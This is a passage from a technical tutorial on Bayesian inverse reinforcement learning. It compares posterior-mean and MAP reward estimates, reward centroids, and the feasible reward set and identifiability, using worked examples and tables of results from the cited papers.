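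The policy that is best for the average reward may not be best for any of the candidate rewards. Suppose that in the office-supplies game the learner knows only that θ is either 0 or 1, with equal odds. The demonstrator then cares only about staples or only about paperclips, and the best batch is 90 of whichever one that is. At the mean, θ = 0.5, the learner makes 50 of each, which earns 50 for certain. A batch of 90 staples would earn either 90 or nothing, an average of 45, and so would a batch of 90 paperclips. The even split is therefore the learner's best choice, even though one of the other batches would earn more, because the learner doesn't know which one.

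In their gridworld tests of QVIRL, Bajgar and colleagues compared several policies under ValueWalk's posterior. On the scale used earlier, where 100 is optimal under the true reward, the posterior-mean policy had an expected return of 112.1 under the posterior, while the policy that is optimal for the true reward had only 64.0. Under the true reward, the optimal policy scores 100 and the posterior-mean policy scores the 75.4 reported earlier. The demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 states, and in many of the others the posterior gave substantial probability to negative rewards, which the truly optimal policy does nothing to avoid. The theorem therefore guarantees the best policy given the learner's beliefs, but that policy can fall short of the optimum under the true reward.

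Only the average reward of each state matters in the proof, so the learner can ignore how uncertain each reward is and whether the rewards of two states tend to be high together. This helps explain why AVRIL's posterior-mean policy did worse than random. AVRIL's posterior was overconfident, but a posterior with the right averages and the wrong spread still leads to the right policy, so the averages must have been wrong too. Bajgar and colleagues plotted the posteriors for a few states and found that AVRIL's means lay too close to the prior.

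The average depends on the scale of each candidate reward, which demonstrations often don't determine (discussed in a later section). If the second reward in the kitchen example were ten times smaller (−0.5 and 0.1), each candidate would have the same optimal policy. But the average reward would be 2.25 in the kitchen and 0.05 in the hall, so the robot should stay in the kitchen.

A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator sometimes makes mistakes, and the learner doesn't have to copy them. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) point out in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an apprentice that always takes its best action can, with enough knowledge, earn more than the expert. In the office-supplies game with β = 2 and θ = 0.9, the demonstrator makes two paperclips only about 80% of the time. Her average reward is 1.62, while someone with the same options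 who made no mistakes would earn 1.8.

### Deployment in the office-supplies game

The rewards of the learner's three batches, 90θ, 50 and 90(1 − θ), are linear in θ, so the learner can find each batch's expected reward by substituting its posterior mean for θ. With θ set to that mean, it prefers staples to an even split when 90(1 − θ) > 50, or θ < 4/9, and paperclips to an even split when 90θ > 50, or θ > 5/9. It makes 50 of each only if the mean lies between 4/9 and 5/9.

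Before it has seen anything, the learner has a uniform prior with a mean of 1/2, so it would make 50 of each and earn 50. Now suppose the demonstrator makes two staples. Under demonstration by expert she does this whenever θ is below 1/2, so the posterior is uniform on [0, 1/2] and its mean is 1/4. The three batches have these expected rewards:

- 90 paperclips: 90 × 1/4 = 22.5
- 50 of each: 50
- 90 staples: 90 × 3/4 = 67.5

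The learner makes 90 staples. If the demonstrator had made two paperclips, the mean of θ would be 3/4 and the learner would make 90 paperclips, again with an expected reward of 67.5. The demonstrator makes one of each only if θ is exactly 1/2, which has probability zero under the prior. A demonstration of two items therefore raises the learner's expected reward from 50 to 67.5.

In this game, the best response makes the same choice as plain imitation, even in the earlier case of θ = 0.52, where an even split would have earned more. The learner can't avoid this mistake, because a demonstrator with θ = 0.52 and one with θ = 0.95 both make two paperclips. But the mistake is rare and small. After seeing two staples, the learner chooses the wrong batch only if θ is between 4/9 and 1/2, which has probability 1/9. The loss grows from 0 to 5 across that range and averages 2.5, so the Bayesian regret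 is 1/9 × 2.5, or about 0.28.

The mean of θ depends on which policy the learner assumes the demonstrator follows. To illustrate their theorem, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a different demonstrator, who makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, one of each if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips otherwise. After seeing two staples, the learner puts the mean at 1/6 instead of 1/4, but it still makes 90 staples. The demonstrator can now also make one of each, in which case the mean is 1/2 and the learner responds with an even split.

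The same calculation works for the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator of the previous section. After she made two paperclips, the posterior mean of θ was 0.76, so the learner makes 90 paperclips, for an expected reward of 90 × 0.76 ≈ 69. Averaging the rewards over the three candidate values of θ (0.1, 0.5 and 0.9) gives the same number: 0.03 × 9 + 0.28 × 45 + 0.69 × 81 ≈ 69.

### When can the learner average θ itself?

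The two versions of the theorem average different things. Ramachandran and Amir average the reward function. The formal statement of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues has the learner act on the mean θ. These agree if the reward is affine in θ, meaning that it has the form

$$R(s,a;\theta) = c(s,a) + \theta\cdot\phi(s,a),$$

a part that does not involve θ plus a part that is linear in it. The office-supplies reward qualifies, since θp + (1 − θ)q = q + θ(p − q). So does any reward that is a weighted sum of known features with θ as the weights.

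Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define their game for any reward function with parameters θ, though, and the formal statement is false for that general game. Suppose θ is 0 or 1 with equal odds and an action has reward 4(θ − ½)². The reward is 1 in either case, but the formula gives 0 at the mean, θ = ½. A learner that averaged the reward function would take the action, but one that planned with the mean θ would reject it for any alternative with a small sure reward, such as 0.1.

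One such reward appears in a simulated feeding task from *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024). A robot arm has to bring a spoon to an unknown position, and its reward is minus the distance between the spoon and that position. The unknown parameters are the coordinates of the goal, and distance is not affine in them. The robot learned from a person's preferences between options, but the averaging problem would be the same with demonstrations. Suppose the goal lies on a line, at 0 cm with probability 0.7 and at 10 cm with probability 0.3. The mean goal is 3 cm, and a spoon placed there misses by 3 cm or 7 cm, which is 4.2 cm on average. A spoon placed at 0 cm maximizes the average reward and misses by only 3 cm on average.

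Whether the condition holds depends on how the reward is parameterized. Ramachandran and Amir give every state its own unknown reward, so θ is the list of rewards and averaging θ averages the reward function. The first example becomes affine if the unknown is η = (θ − ½)² instead of θ. In principle, one can always compute the reward function for each sample from the posterior and average those functions. With a large state space this may take more work than averaging a few parameters, but it still leaves only one planning problem to solve.

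### What else does the result need?

The proof took the visit counts outside the average because they were the same for every candidate reward. This requires that nothing the learner sees during deployment depends on θ. If something did, the learner could change its behaviour in response, and its visit counts would then differ between candidates. The apprenticeship game meets this condition because the learner gets no evidence about θ after the learning phase.

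In the kitchen example, suppose the robot hears, after staying for one step, whether the demonstrator likes it there. A robot that stays and listens earns 50 if she does and −1.4 if she doesn't, because in that case it leaves for the hall one step late, after two steps in the kitchen. The average is 24.3, compared with 4.5 for leaving at once. A robot that follows the optimal policy for the average reward leaves at once and never finds out whether she likes it there. A later section covers learners that can gather evidence as they work.

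The same point limits how the theorem applies to the learning phase. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the learner's whole best response as inferring the reward and then acting on its mean. That description is complete for the office-supplies game, where the learner's move in the learning phase has no effect. In other games, the learner's early moves could earn reward or change the situations in which the demonstrator acts, so a best response would also have to include choosing those moves well.

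The learner also needs to know the transition probabilities. Value is linear in the reward but not in the transitions, so the learner can't handle uncertainty about the transitions by averaging them. Suppose a machine gives a reward of 1 at every step while it runs, and the learner thinks it equally likely that the machine will run forever or stop after one step. With γ = 0.9, the machine is worth 10 or 1, an average of 5.5. If the learner averages the transitions, it gets a machine that keeps running with probability 0.5 at each step, which is worth only 1 / (1 − 0.45) ≈ 1.8. It would then wrongly give up the machine for a sure reward of 3.

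Ramachandran and Amir ask in their conclusion how robust the learned reward or policy would be if the expert and the learner faced different transitions. The theorem still holds if the learner knows both sets of transitions, because it can use the expert's to interpret her actions and its own to plan. Kleine Buening and colleagues have the expert demonstrate the same task in several environments with known transitions. All the demonstrations update a single posterior over rewards, and the learner can plan with the average reward in any of the environments.

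They also prove that if the lowest achievable Bayesian regret is zero even in the worst environment, the posterior-mean reward leads to an optimal policy in every environment. Regret is never negative, so an average of zero means that the regret is zero for every reward the learner still considers possible. These rewards may assign different values, but some policy is optimal for all of them. The guarantee covers the true reward only if the posterior has not ruled it out.

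Finally, the learner's objective has to be expected total reward. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues start from the same result, that maximising expected return comes down to planning for the expected reward, but say this may not be enough where safety is critical. The posterior-mean policy treats a sure reward of 0 and an even chance of 50 or −50 as equally good, which is how it valued staying in the kitchen. A later section covers learners that try to avoid the −50.

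### Does the result hold for every way of adding up the losses?

Ramachandran and Amir state their theorem in terms of loss. For a given reward R, a policy's loss in a state is the value of the optimal policy there minus the value of the policy in question. That gives one loss per state, and they combine the losses with a p-norm:

$$L^p(R,\pi) = \Big(\sum_s \big(V^*(s,R) - V^\pi(s,R)\big)^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

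This quantity is the sum of the losses when p = 1 and the square root of the sum of their squares when p = 2. According to the theorem, the posterior-mean policy minimises its expected value for all p.

The proof shows that the posterior-mean policy minimises the expected loss in each state, and concludes that it also minimises the expected norm. This follows for p = 1, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, but not for larger p, because the expected norm then also depends on which losses occur together.

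One counterexample is a task with two separate decision states, X and Y. The learner picks action a or b in each. Every action leads to its own end state, where there is nothing left to decide, so losses occur only in X and Y. Two rewards are equally likely. Under the first, action a loses 0.9 in X and 1 in Y, and action b loses nothing. Under the second, action a loses nothing, and action b loses 1 in X and 0.9 in Y.

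In X, action a has an expected loss of 0.45 and b has 0.5. In Y, the losses are reversed. The posterior-mean policy therefore picks a in X and b in Y.

| Action in X, action in Y | Losses under the first reward | Losses under the second reward | Expected 1-norm | Expected 2-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b (posterior-mean policy) | 0.9, 0 | 0, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| a, a | 0.9, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
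| b, b | 0, 0 | 1, 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| b, a | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The posterior-mean policy is best by the 1-norm but clearly not by the 2-norm. Taking action a in both states puts both losses under the same reward, and the 2-norm of 0.9 and 1 is 1.35, well below their sum. Spreading the losses across the two rewards gives no such reduction. Replacing 0.9 with a number close enough to 1 gives a counterexample for any p-norm with p above 1.

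The error has little effect on apprenticeship learning, because a learner starts in one state and what matters is its loss averaged over the states it might start in. This average is a weighted sum of the losses in each state, so a policy that minimises the expected loss in every state also minimises the expected average, whatever the weights. If the learner is equally likely to start in X or Y, the posterior-mean policy has an expected loss of 0.45 and the policy that always takes a has 0.475. Kleine Buening and colleagues define Bayesian regret with a starting distribution, and Ramachandran and Amir used the 1-norm to measure policy loss in their experiments.

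## Would the most probable reward be a better estimate than the average?

Averaging the reward over the whole posterior takes a lot of computation. Finding the reward function with the highest posterior density, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, usually takes much less. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued that the MAP estimate is also better, because acting on the average reward can lead the learner to contradict the demonstrations. This seems to conflict with the proof that no policy has a higher expected value than the posterior-mean policy.

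### Each estimate minimises a different loss

Ramachandran and Amir point out that the posterior mean minimises the expected squared error of the estimate, and the posterior median minimises the expected absolute error. The MAP estimate minimises a loss under which every wrong answer is equally bad.

An apprentice has no stake in estimating θ accurately for its own sake. It earns reward for what it does. Suppose that in the office-supplies game the learner's posterior puts probability 0.4 on θ = 0.9, 0.3 on θ = 0.4 and 0.3 on θ = 0.2. The three estimates then lead to three different batches:

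| Estimate | Value of θ | Batch the learner makes | Expected reward under the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.54 | 50 of each | 50 |
| Median | 0.4 | 90 staples | 41.4 |
| MAP | 0.9 | 90 paperclips | 48.6 |

The mean is the best estimate here because the reward is linear in θ. Another weakness of the MAP estimate is that, when θ is continuous, it depends on how we describe the reward. If the posterior density of θ is 2θ on [0, 1], the MAP estimate is θ = 1. If we describe the same belief in terms of η = θ², the density is uniform and has no peak. The average reward function is the same under both descriptions.

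### A chain where the average contradicts the demonstrator

Choi and Kim's example has five states in a row and two actions. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always jumps to the leftmost state. The leftmost state has reward 0.1, the rightmost has reward 1, and the middle three have 0. With γ = 0.9, the best policy is to try to move right everywhere, and the learner sees the demonstrator do this in every state. The learner already knows that the middle rewards are 0, so it only has to infer the two end rewards, R₁ and R₅, which lie between 0 and 1.

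Choi and Kim used the Boltzmann likelihood and Gaussian priors centred on the true rewards. Even so, the posterior-mean policy chose the jump in the leftmost state, so an agent following it would never leave that state. With a uniform prior, the posterior-mean policy chose the jump in the two leftmost states. The MAP policy matched the demonstrator's under both priors.

If a move off either end leaves the learner where it is, trying to move right everywhere is optimal only when R₅ is at least about 3.9 times R₁. The pairs (R₁, R₅) that satisfy this form a thin triangle covering 13% of the unit square, so a uniform prior puts 87% of its probability on rewards for which the expert's behaviour is not optimal. The demonstrations move probability into the triangle, but the Boltzmann likelihood always leaves some in the rest of the square, where R₁ is often large. The posterior mean would fall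 outside the triangle even if only 17% of the probability were spread evenly outside it and the rest evenly inside.

The MAP estimate avoids this because it depends only on the peak of the posterior. Moving right becomes more probable as R₅ rises and R₁ falls, so under the uniform prior the peak is at R₁ = 0 and R₅ = 1. This reward differs from the true one but has the same optimal policy.

### When the demonstrator never errs

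The conflict disappears if the demonstrator is exactly optimal and the learner knows what she does in every state. Her policy π is optimal under a reward R if no action in any state is better than the one she takes, or Q^π(s, a; R) ≤ V^π(s; R). Both sides are linear in R, so if two rewards satisfy these inequalities, their sum does too, and so does any positive multiple of either. The consistent rewards therefore form a convex cone, and the average of a posterior that lies within the cone stays inside it:

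$$V^\pi(s;\mathbb{E}[R]) - Q^\pi(s,a;\mathbb{E}[R]) = \mathbb{E}\left[V^\pi(s;R) - Q^\pi(s,a;R)\right] \ge 0.$$

In the chain, a learner that trusted the demonstrator completely would have a uniform posterior over the triangle. The posterior mean is R₁ = 0.086 and R₅ = 0.67, a ratio of 7.8, so the learner would move right everywhere.

With an infallible demonstrator, the MAP estimate is the one that can cause trouble. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (2012) truncates a Gaussian prior at the edges of the cone in this case, so the MAP estimate solves a convex quadratic programme. If the prior's peak lies outside the cone, the MAP estimate is on an edge, where another action is as good as hers. For example, if both priors in the chain had the same variance and were centred on 0.5, the MAP estimate would be R₁ = 0.15 and R₅ = 0.59, and in the leftmost state the learner would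 be indifferent between moving right and staying. If the prior peaks at zero reward in every state, so does the posterior, and every policy is optimal under the MAP estimate.

The argument holds only if the learner sees the demonstrator's whole policy. Suppose she passes up a snack worth 0.6 to enter a room with two boxes, where the learner can't see her. One box is worth 1 to her and the other nothing, and the learner thinks each is equally likely to be the valuable one. She was right to enter because she knew which box to open. The learner doesn't know, so the expected value of opening either box is 0.5, and it should take the snack even though she was right to pass it up.

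Agreeing with the demonstrations is therefore not the same as earning the most reward in expectation. Choi and Kim judged the mean by its agreement with the demonstrations, while Ramachandran and Amir's theorem concerns expected reward. A learner can have good reason to depart from what the demonstrator did if it thinks she might have erred, or if it knows less than she did.

### What the experiments found

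That doesn't settle the dispute, because Choi and Kim also measured how much reward the learner lost. Their gridworlds had 24×24 or 32×32 states, and a move failed with probability 0.3. The reward was a weighted sum of features marking regions of the grid, with weights drawn from a Gaussian distribution, and γ was 0.99. For each problem the learner saw ten runs of 50 steps. The mean and MAP methods had the same likelihood and the same prior, either uniform or the true Gaussian. Policy loss is the shortfall in value defined earlier, and weight error is the distance between the true and learned weights. These are averages over ten data sets:

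| Grid and number of weights | Prior | Policy loss, mean | Policy loss, MAP | Weight error, mean | Weight error, MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24×24, 36 | Uniform | 1.38 | 0.13 | 3.27 | 4.45 |
| 24×24, 144 | Uniform | 0.80 | 0.57 | 5.67 | 8.46 |
| 32×32, 64 | Uniform | 0.35 | 1.63 | 3.78 | 5.68 |
| 32×32, 256 | Uniform | 2.24 | 1.34 | 7.89 | 10.50 |
| 24×24, 36 | Gaussian | 2.21 | 0.16 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
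| 24×24, 144 | Gaussian | 0.54 | 0.45 | 1.36 | 1.30 |
| 32×32, 64 | Gaussian | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| 32×32, 256 | Gaussian | 0.90 | 0.77 | 1.71 | 1.62 |

Choi and Kim's figures don't support their claim that MAP was consistently better than the mean on both policy loss and weight error. MAP had a lower policy loss in seven of the eight comparisons and a clearly higher one in the eighth, the 32×32 grid with 64 weights and a uniform prior. With a uniform prior, the mean had the lower weight error in every comparison.

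The Gaussian rows are the most puzzling. The learner had the correct prior there, so if the likelihood had also been correct and the mean exact, no method could have had a lower average policy loss than the posterior-mean policy. Yet MAP did better in all four rows. Chance may explain some of this, since there were only ten data sets. The likelihood was also wrong, because it allowed for mistakes that the expert never made. *Hierarchical Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2014) later let the learner estimate β instead of fixing it at 1. With optimal experts, the estimate was much higher than 1, and the policy loss was well below that of MAP with β fixed.

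Sampling error could also explain why MAP did better than the mean in Choi and Kim's 2014 experiments. They estimated the mean with a random walk like PolicyWalk, which can take very long to produce independent samples. They stopped the walk after 20,000 steps but ran the MAP search until it converged, so the walk may have been too short to estimate the mean accurately.

The MAP search follows the gradient of the posterior uphill. This works because optimal values are convex in the reward and differentiable almost everywhere, although the search may stop at a local peak. Rewards with the same optimal policy share a gradient of the optimal value, so the algorithm stores each policy with the cone of rewards for which it is optimal, and plans again only when the reward lies outside every stored cone. This made the search 1.5 to 4.2 times faster.

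Choi and Kim also tried a simulated car race in which the expert earned 1 at the goal and 0.1 for every step at high speed on the track. Both methods overestimated the reward for speed, at 0.32 for the mean and 0.29 for MAP, and the mean learner's estimate for the goal was slightly lower (0.96 against 1.00). Although these estimates differed only slightly, the mean learner spent far longer driving fast before finishing. It took 33 steps on average to reach the goal, compared with 25 for the MAP learner and 20 for the expert. With a second expert, who preferred to drive slowly, both methods recovered the right behaviour.

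*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) reported a similar result for Atari games. It learned a posterior over rewards from preferences, then trained one policy on the mean reward and another on the MAP reward. In one game, the MAP policy did much better than the mean policy, and its expected return under the posterior was also higher. By Ramachandran and Amir's theorem, the second result should be impossible if each policy is optimal for its own reward, so training probably failed to find the best policy for the mean reward. In large problems, the error in planning for the mean reward can therefore outweigh its theoretical advantage.

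### Older algorithms as MAP estimates

Choi and Kim's second argument for MAP is that it unifies earlier work. They write the likelihood as

$$P(D \mid R) \propto e^{\beta f(D;R)},$$

where f measures how well the reward R fits the demonstrations D. The logarithm of the posterior is then βf(D; R) + log P(R) plus a constant, so the MAP estimate maximises fit plus a term for the prior. Many IRL algorithms already maximise a measure of fit minus a penalty on the reward, and the penalty can be read as a prior:

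| Algorithm | What counts as a good fit | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell's method for recorded runs | The demonstrator's value is close to the optimal value under R | Uniform |
| Maximum-margin planning, without its loss term | The same | Gaussian |
| MWAL, a game-theoretic method | The learner's feature totals match or beat hers, judged by the worst feature | Uniform |
| Policy matching | The policy for R picks actions about as often as she does | Uniform |
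| Maximum-entropy IRL | Her paths are probable under R | Uniform |

The logarithm of a Gaussian density contains −‖θ‖²/2σ², which is the usual penalty on large weights. A Laplacian density penalizes their absolute values instead. Ramachandran and Amir had already proved that Ng and Russell's method for a fully known optimal policy is the MAP estimate under a Laplacian prior.

Not all of these are strictly MAP estimates. Maximum-margin planning looks for a reward under which the demonstrator beats every alternative by a margin, but Choi and Kim leave out the loss term that creates the margin. Without that term, a reward of zero everywhere fits perfectly and has no penalty, so it is normally the solution. For every row except the last, e^(βf) is a score rather than a probability of the demonstrations. The constant omitted by the ∝ sign then generally depends on R, and dropping it can shift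 the estimate, just as dropping the Boltzmann denominator did earlier.

### Posteriors with several peaks

Ramachandran and Amir considered the MAP estimate and rejected it four years before Choi and Kim's paper. They argued that posteriors over rewards typically have several peaks, and that the mean represents such a distribution better than the highest peak does. In their example, the demonstrator keeps returning to one state, where her action either leaves her there or takes her at random to one of two other states. A high reward in any of the three states would explain this behavior, but a single peak would account for only one of them.

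The highest peak may also contain little of the probability. Suppose the posterior in the office-supplies game has density 5 for θ between 0 and 0.04, and density 1.6 for θ between 0.5 and 1. The MAP estimate lies in the narrow range, so a learner that uses it makes 90 staples, although the probability that the expert prefers paperclips is 80%. The mean is 0.604, so a learner that uses the mean makes 90 paperclips. Their expected reward is 54, compared with 36 for the staples.

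When a posterior has several peaks, its mean can fall between them, at a reward that nobody is likely to have. That mean would describe the demonstrator badly, but the policy that is optimal for it is still the best compromise between the peaks.

### Averaging over every consistent reward

The average also depends on the prior, and a prior that looks neutral may not be. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) proved in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* that a uniform prior over rewards between −1 and 1 can make some policies more probable than others before the learner has seen anything. For example, suppose one action keeps the learner in a room with one activity, and the other leads to a room with a choice of two. If every activity has an independent uniform reward and γ is close to 1, moving to the second room is optimal about two times in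 three, because the better of two draws is usually higher than a single draw.

Their alternative limits the optimal values and the advantages instead of the rewards. An action's advantage is its value minus the value of the best action in that state, so it is zero or negative. Under a uniform distribution over the rewards within these limits, every deterministic policy is equally likely to be optimal. The learner then averages the rewards in this set that are consistent with the demonstrations to get the reward centroid. Because value is linear in the reward, planning with the centroid minimises the average loss over those consistent rewards, even if the learner must also keep some cost within a budget.

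The centroid needs no sampling. For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with known β, every consistent reward has the form

$$r(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')] + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi^H(a\mid s)}{\max_{a'}\pi^H(a'\mid s)},$$

where V can be any function of the state. The limits on V are symmetric around zero, so V averages out and only the last term remains. If she picks three actions with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, their centroid rewards are 0, −1.25 and −1.95, up to the factor 1/β. For an exactly optimal demonstrator, the centroid is simpler still. After rescaling, it is 1 for her action in each state she visits and 0 for the other actions there. In states she never visits, every action gets 1/A, where A is the number of actions.

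Lazzati and Metelli proved that if the learner knows the demonstrator's policy and the model of her behaviour is right, the best policy for the centroid is also optimal under her true reward in the original environment. A Boltzmann demonstrator's most frequent action is always the best one under every reward consistent with her policy. Choi and Kim's objection that the average can contradict the demonstrator therefore applies to a noisy demonstrator only while the learner is still unsure of her action probabilities.

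Learning the centroid for an optimal demonstrator takes little data. If the demonstrator visits 20 states, and each run is long enough and has at least a 10% chance of passing through any given state among them, 60 runs are enough to recover the centroid exactly with 95% probability.

The centroid can do poorly in new environments. Lazzati and Metelli tested it on 10×10 grids in which the arrow actions moved the learner in the opposite direction from the demonstrator. The learner still mostly tried to repeat the demonstrator's actions in the states she had visited. Without any assumption about which rewards are plausible, the centroid rewards her movements rather than whatever she was trying to reach. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that Fu, Luo and Levine had already considered the maximum-entropy version of this reward in 2017 and found that it could fail in new environments. The method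 is limited to problems small enough to list every state, and the equal shares it gives to policies may not carry over to an environment with different transitions.

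## What can demonstrations not tell the learner?

More demonstrations sharpen the learner's belief only between rewards that predict different behaviour. Suppose two sets of reward parameters, θ and θ′, give every action the same probability in every state. Their likelihoods are then equal for any record D, and Bayes' rule leaves the odds between them where they started:

$$\frac{P(\theta \mid D)}{P(\theta' \mid D)} = \frac{P(\theta)}{P(\theta')}.$$

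If the learner's prior makes θ twice as probable as θ′, its posterior will too, even after a million demonstrations, so the relative weights of the two in its posterior mean come entirely from the prior. This can do harm only if the learner's own task makes it choose between them.

### Changes to the reward that leave behaviour alone

If every step earns the same reward, every policy is optimal, so a constant reward is consistent with anything an optimal demonstrator does. Adding the same amount to the reward at every step raises the value of all policies equally, so it doesn't change how they rank. Multiplying the reward by a positive number doesn't change the ranking either.

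Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a less obvious change, potential-based shaping. Pick any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole run these bonuses cancel, except for one term:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0).$$

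The total depends only on the starting state, so it can't change which policy is best.

For example, suppose the demonstrator stands in a lobby with two buttons. The right button takes her to a garden and the left to a garage, and the task ends after one step in either. She always presses right. She may enjoy pressing that button, which we can model as a reward of 1 for the press (the button reward). Or she may enjoy the garden, which we can model as a reward of 1.11 for the step she spends there (the garden reward). With γ = 0.9, pressing right is worth about 1 and pressing left 0 under either reward. A potential of −1.11 on the garden and 0 everywhere else turns the button reward into the garden reward, because it adds 0.9 × (−1.11) ≈ −1 to the press and 1.11 to the step in the garden.

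Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that without further assumptions about the MDP, any change to the reward other than shaping and positive scaling can make the optimal policy suboptimal. But a learner usually knows more, because it watches the demonstrator in one particular MDP, where many more rewards fit her behaviour than these changes produce.

### The feasible reward set

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell described all the rewards that make a known policy optimal. The derivation is short if the reward depends only on the state, and Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, goes through it step by step. The demonstrator earns R(s) whatever she does in s, so her actions matter only through where they lead. Her policy π is optimal if, in every state, her action leads to next states at least as valuable on average as those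 any other action a leads to:

$$T^\pi V^\pi \ge T^a V^\pi \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

Here T^a is the transition table for a learner that takes action a everywhere, and the inequality holds for each state separately. Substituting V^π = (I − γT^π)⁻¹R from the proof of the posterior-mean theorem gives

$$(T^\pi - T^a)(I - \gamma T^\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

The rewards that satisfy all these inequalities make up the feasible reward set. Some definitions also include rewards under which the behaviour is suboptimal by up to a stated amount. The triangle of consistent rewards in Choi and Kim's chain is a feasible reward set.

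Suppose the demonstrator can walk freely between a shop and a park, and always goes to the park and stays there. The inequalities then reduce to R(park) ≥ R(shop). The feasible pairs (R(park), R(shop)) include (1, 0), (100, 0), (−2, −7) and the constant reward (3, 3). Many rewards therefore fit the same behavior, a problem Ng and Russell called degeneracy. They proposed picking the feasible reward that separates the demonstrator's policy most clearly from the alternatives. The MAP estimate and the reward centroid are other ways to choose.

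The set is larger if the reward can also depend on the action. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, showed how to build every reward with a given set of optimal actions. Choose any value V(s) for each state, and a penalty for each action that is zero if the action is optimal and positive if not. The average reward for taking a in s is then

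$$R(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right] - \text{penalty}(s,a).$$

Suppose there are 100 states and four actions, with one optimal action in each state. There are then 100 state values and 300 penalties for suboptimal actions to choose, which is as many free numbers as there are rewards. An optimal demonstrator therefore rules out regions of the reward space but doesn't fix any reward exactly.

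This assumes that the learner knows all the optimal actions in every state. If a demonstrator always takes the same one of two equally good actions, the learner can't tell that they are equally good, which is why the constant reward stays feasible for the park. If the learner sees only her runs, it knows even less about states she never visits. The rewards there can be almost anything, as long as they don't give her a reason to go there.

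### What does a noisy demonstrator reveal?

A demonstrator who sometimes errs reveals more about her reward, because how often she makes an error depends on how much reward it loses her. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out what the learner can infer from a causal-entropy demonstrator (one with "soft" values) if it knows β and her exact policy. For each choice of V, exactly one reward produces her policy. That reward has the form given for the Boltzmann demonstrator in the previous section, with (1/β) log π^H(a | s) as its last term.

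With 100 states and four actions, there are 400 unknown rewards. The expert's policy supplies three independent numbers per state, because the four probabilities sum to 1, so it determines 300 of the unknowns and leaves 100 free. The free unknowns are the values V(s), and changing them amounts to potential-based shaping. Skalse and colleagues proved that a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator leaves the same ambiguity.

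In the lobby with β = 2, she presses right with probability e² / (e² + 1), or 88%, under both the button reward and the garden reward, so the learner can't tell whether she likes the button or the garden. It can rule out a constant reward, which predicts 50%, and a button reward of 2, which predicts 98%.

The learner can rule out the larger reward only because it knows β. If it didn't, it couldn't tell a careful person with mild preferences from a careless person with strong ones, because a larger β has the same effect as larger rewards.

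Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished learning the total reward of a run from learning the reward of each step. They considered maximum-entropy demonstrators in tasks with a known starting state, deterministic transitions and a fixed number of steps. The probability of a run is then proportional to e raised to the power of its total reward, so the learner can calculate the difference between two runs' rewards from the ratio of their probabilities. In the lobby, it learns that going right is worth 1 more than going left, but not which step earned the 1. Each run gives an equation that sums the rewards of its steps, and the learner can recover those rewards only if the equations have a single solution.

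A deadline can supply the missing equations. If the lobby task ended with the press, a demonstrator who liked the garden would have no reason to prefer either button, so she would press right half the time, while one who liked the button would still press it 88% of the time. Cao and colleagues extended this kind of result to random transitions. In one of their results, for transitions that are certain, the demonstrator can stay in the starting state and can reach every other state within d steps. Her behaviour under any deadline of at least d + 1 steps then determines the whole reward function up to a constant, provided that the reward does not change over time and the learner knows what the final state is worth.

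Kim and colleagues also gave a case in which the learner can't work out even the rewards of whole runs. Every action sends the demonstrator to a random state, and one state earns 10 more than the rest. Her actions don't affect her chance of reaching it, so she acts completely at random, as she would if all states were equally good.

### Watching in more than one environment

The learner can solve the lobby puzzle if someone swaps the wires so that the right button leads to the garage. A demonstrator who likes the button keeps pressing right, and one who likes the garden switches to the left. Watching someone less patient can also help. With γ = 0.5, the garden reward makes the right button worth 0.5 × 1.11 = 0.56. If β = 2, she presses it 75% of the time, compared with 88% under the button reward. An optimal demonstrator would press right under either reward, so this comparison helps only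 if the demonstrator is noisy.

Cao and colleagues proved the general version. If two causal-entropy demonstrators share a reward but have different discount factors or transitions, their policies determine the reward up to a constant, as long as the two environments differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains this condition in terms of shaping. The demonstrations in each environment are consistent with a family of shaped rewards. The ambiguity remains if one potential in the first environment and another in the second produce the same shaped reward.

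Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a test that a computer can run. Both policies must come from the same reward, so for every state and action

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi_1(a \mid s) + V_1(s) - \gamma_1\mathbb{E}_1\left[V_1(s')\right] = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi_2(a \mid s) + V_2(s) - \gamma_2\mathbb{E}_2\left[V_2(s')\right].$$

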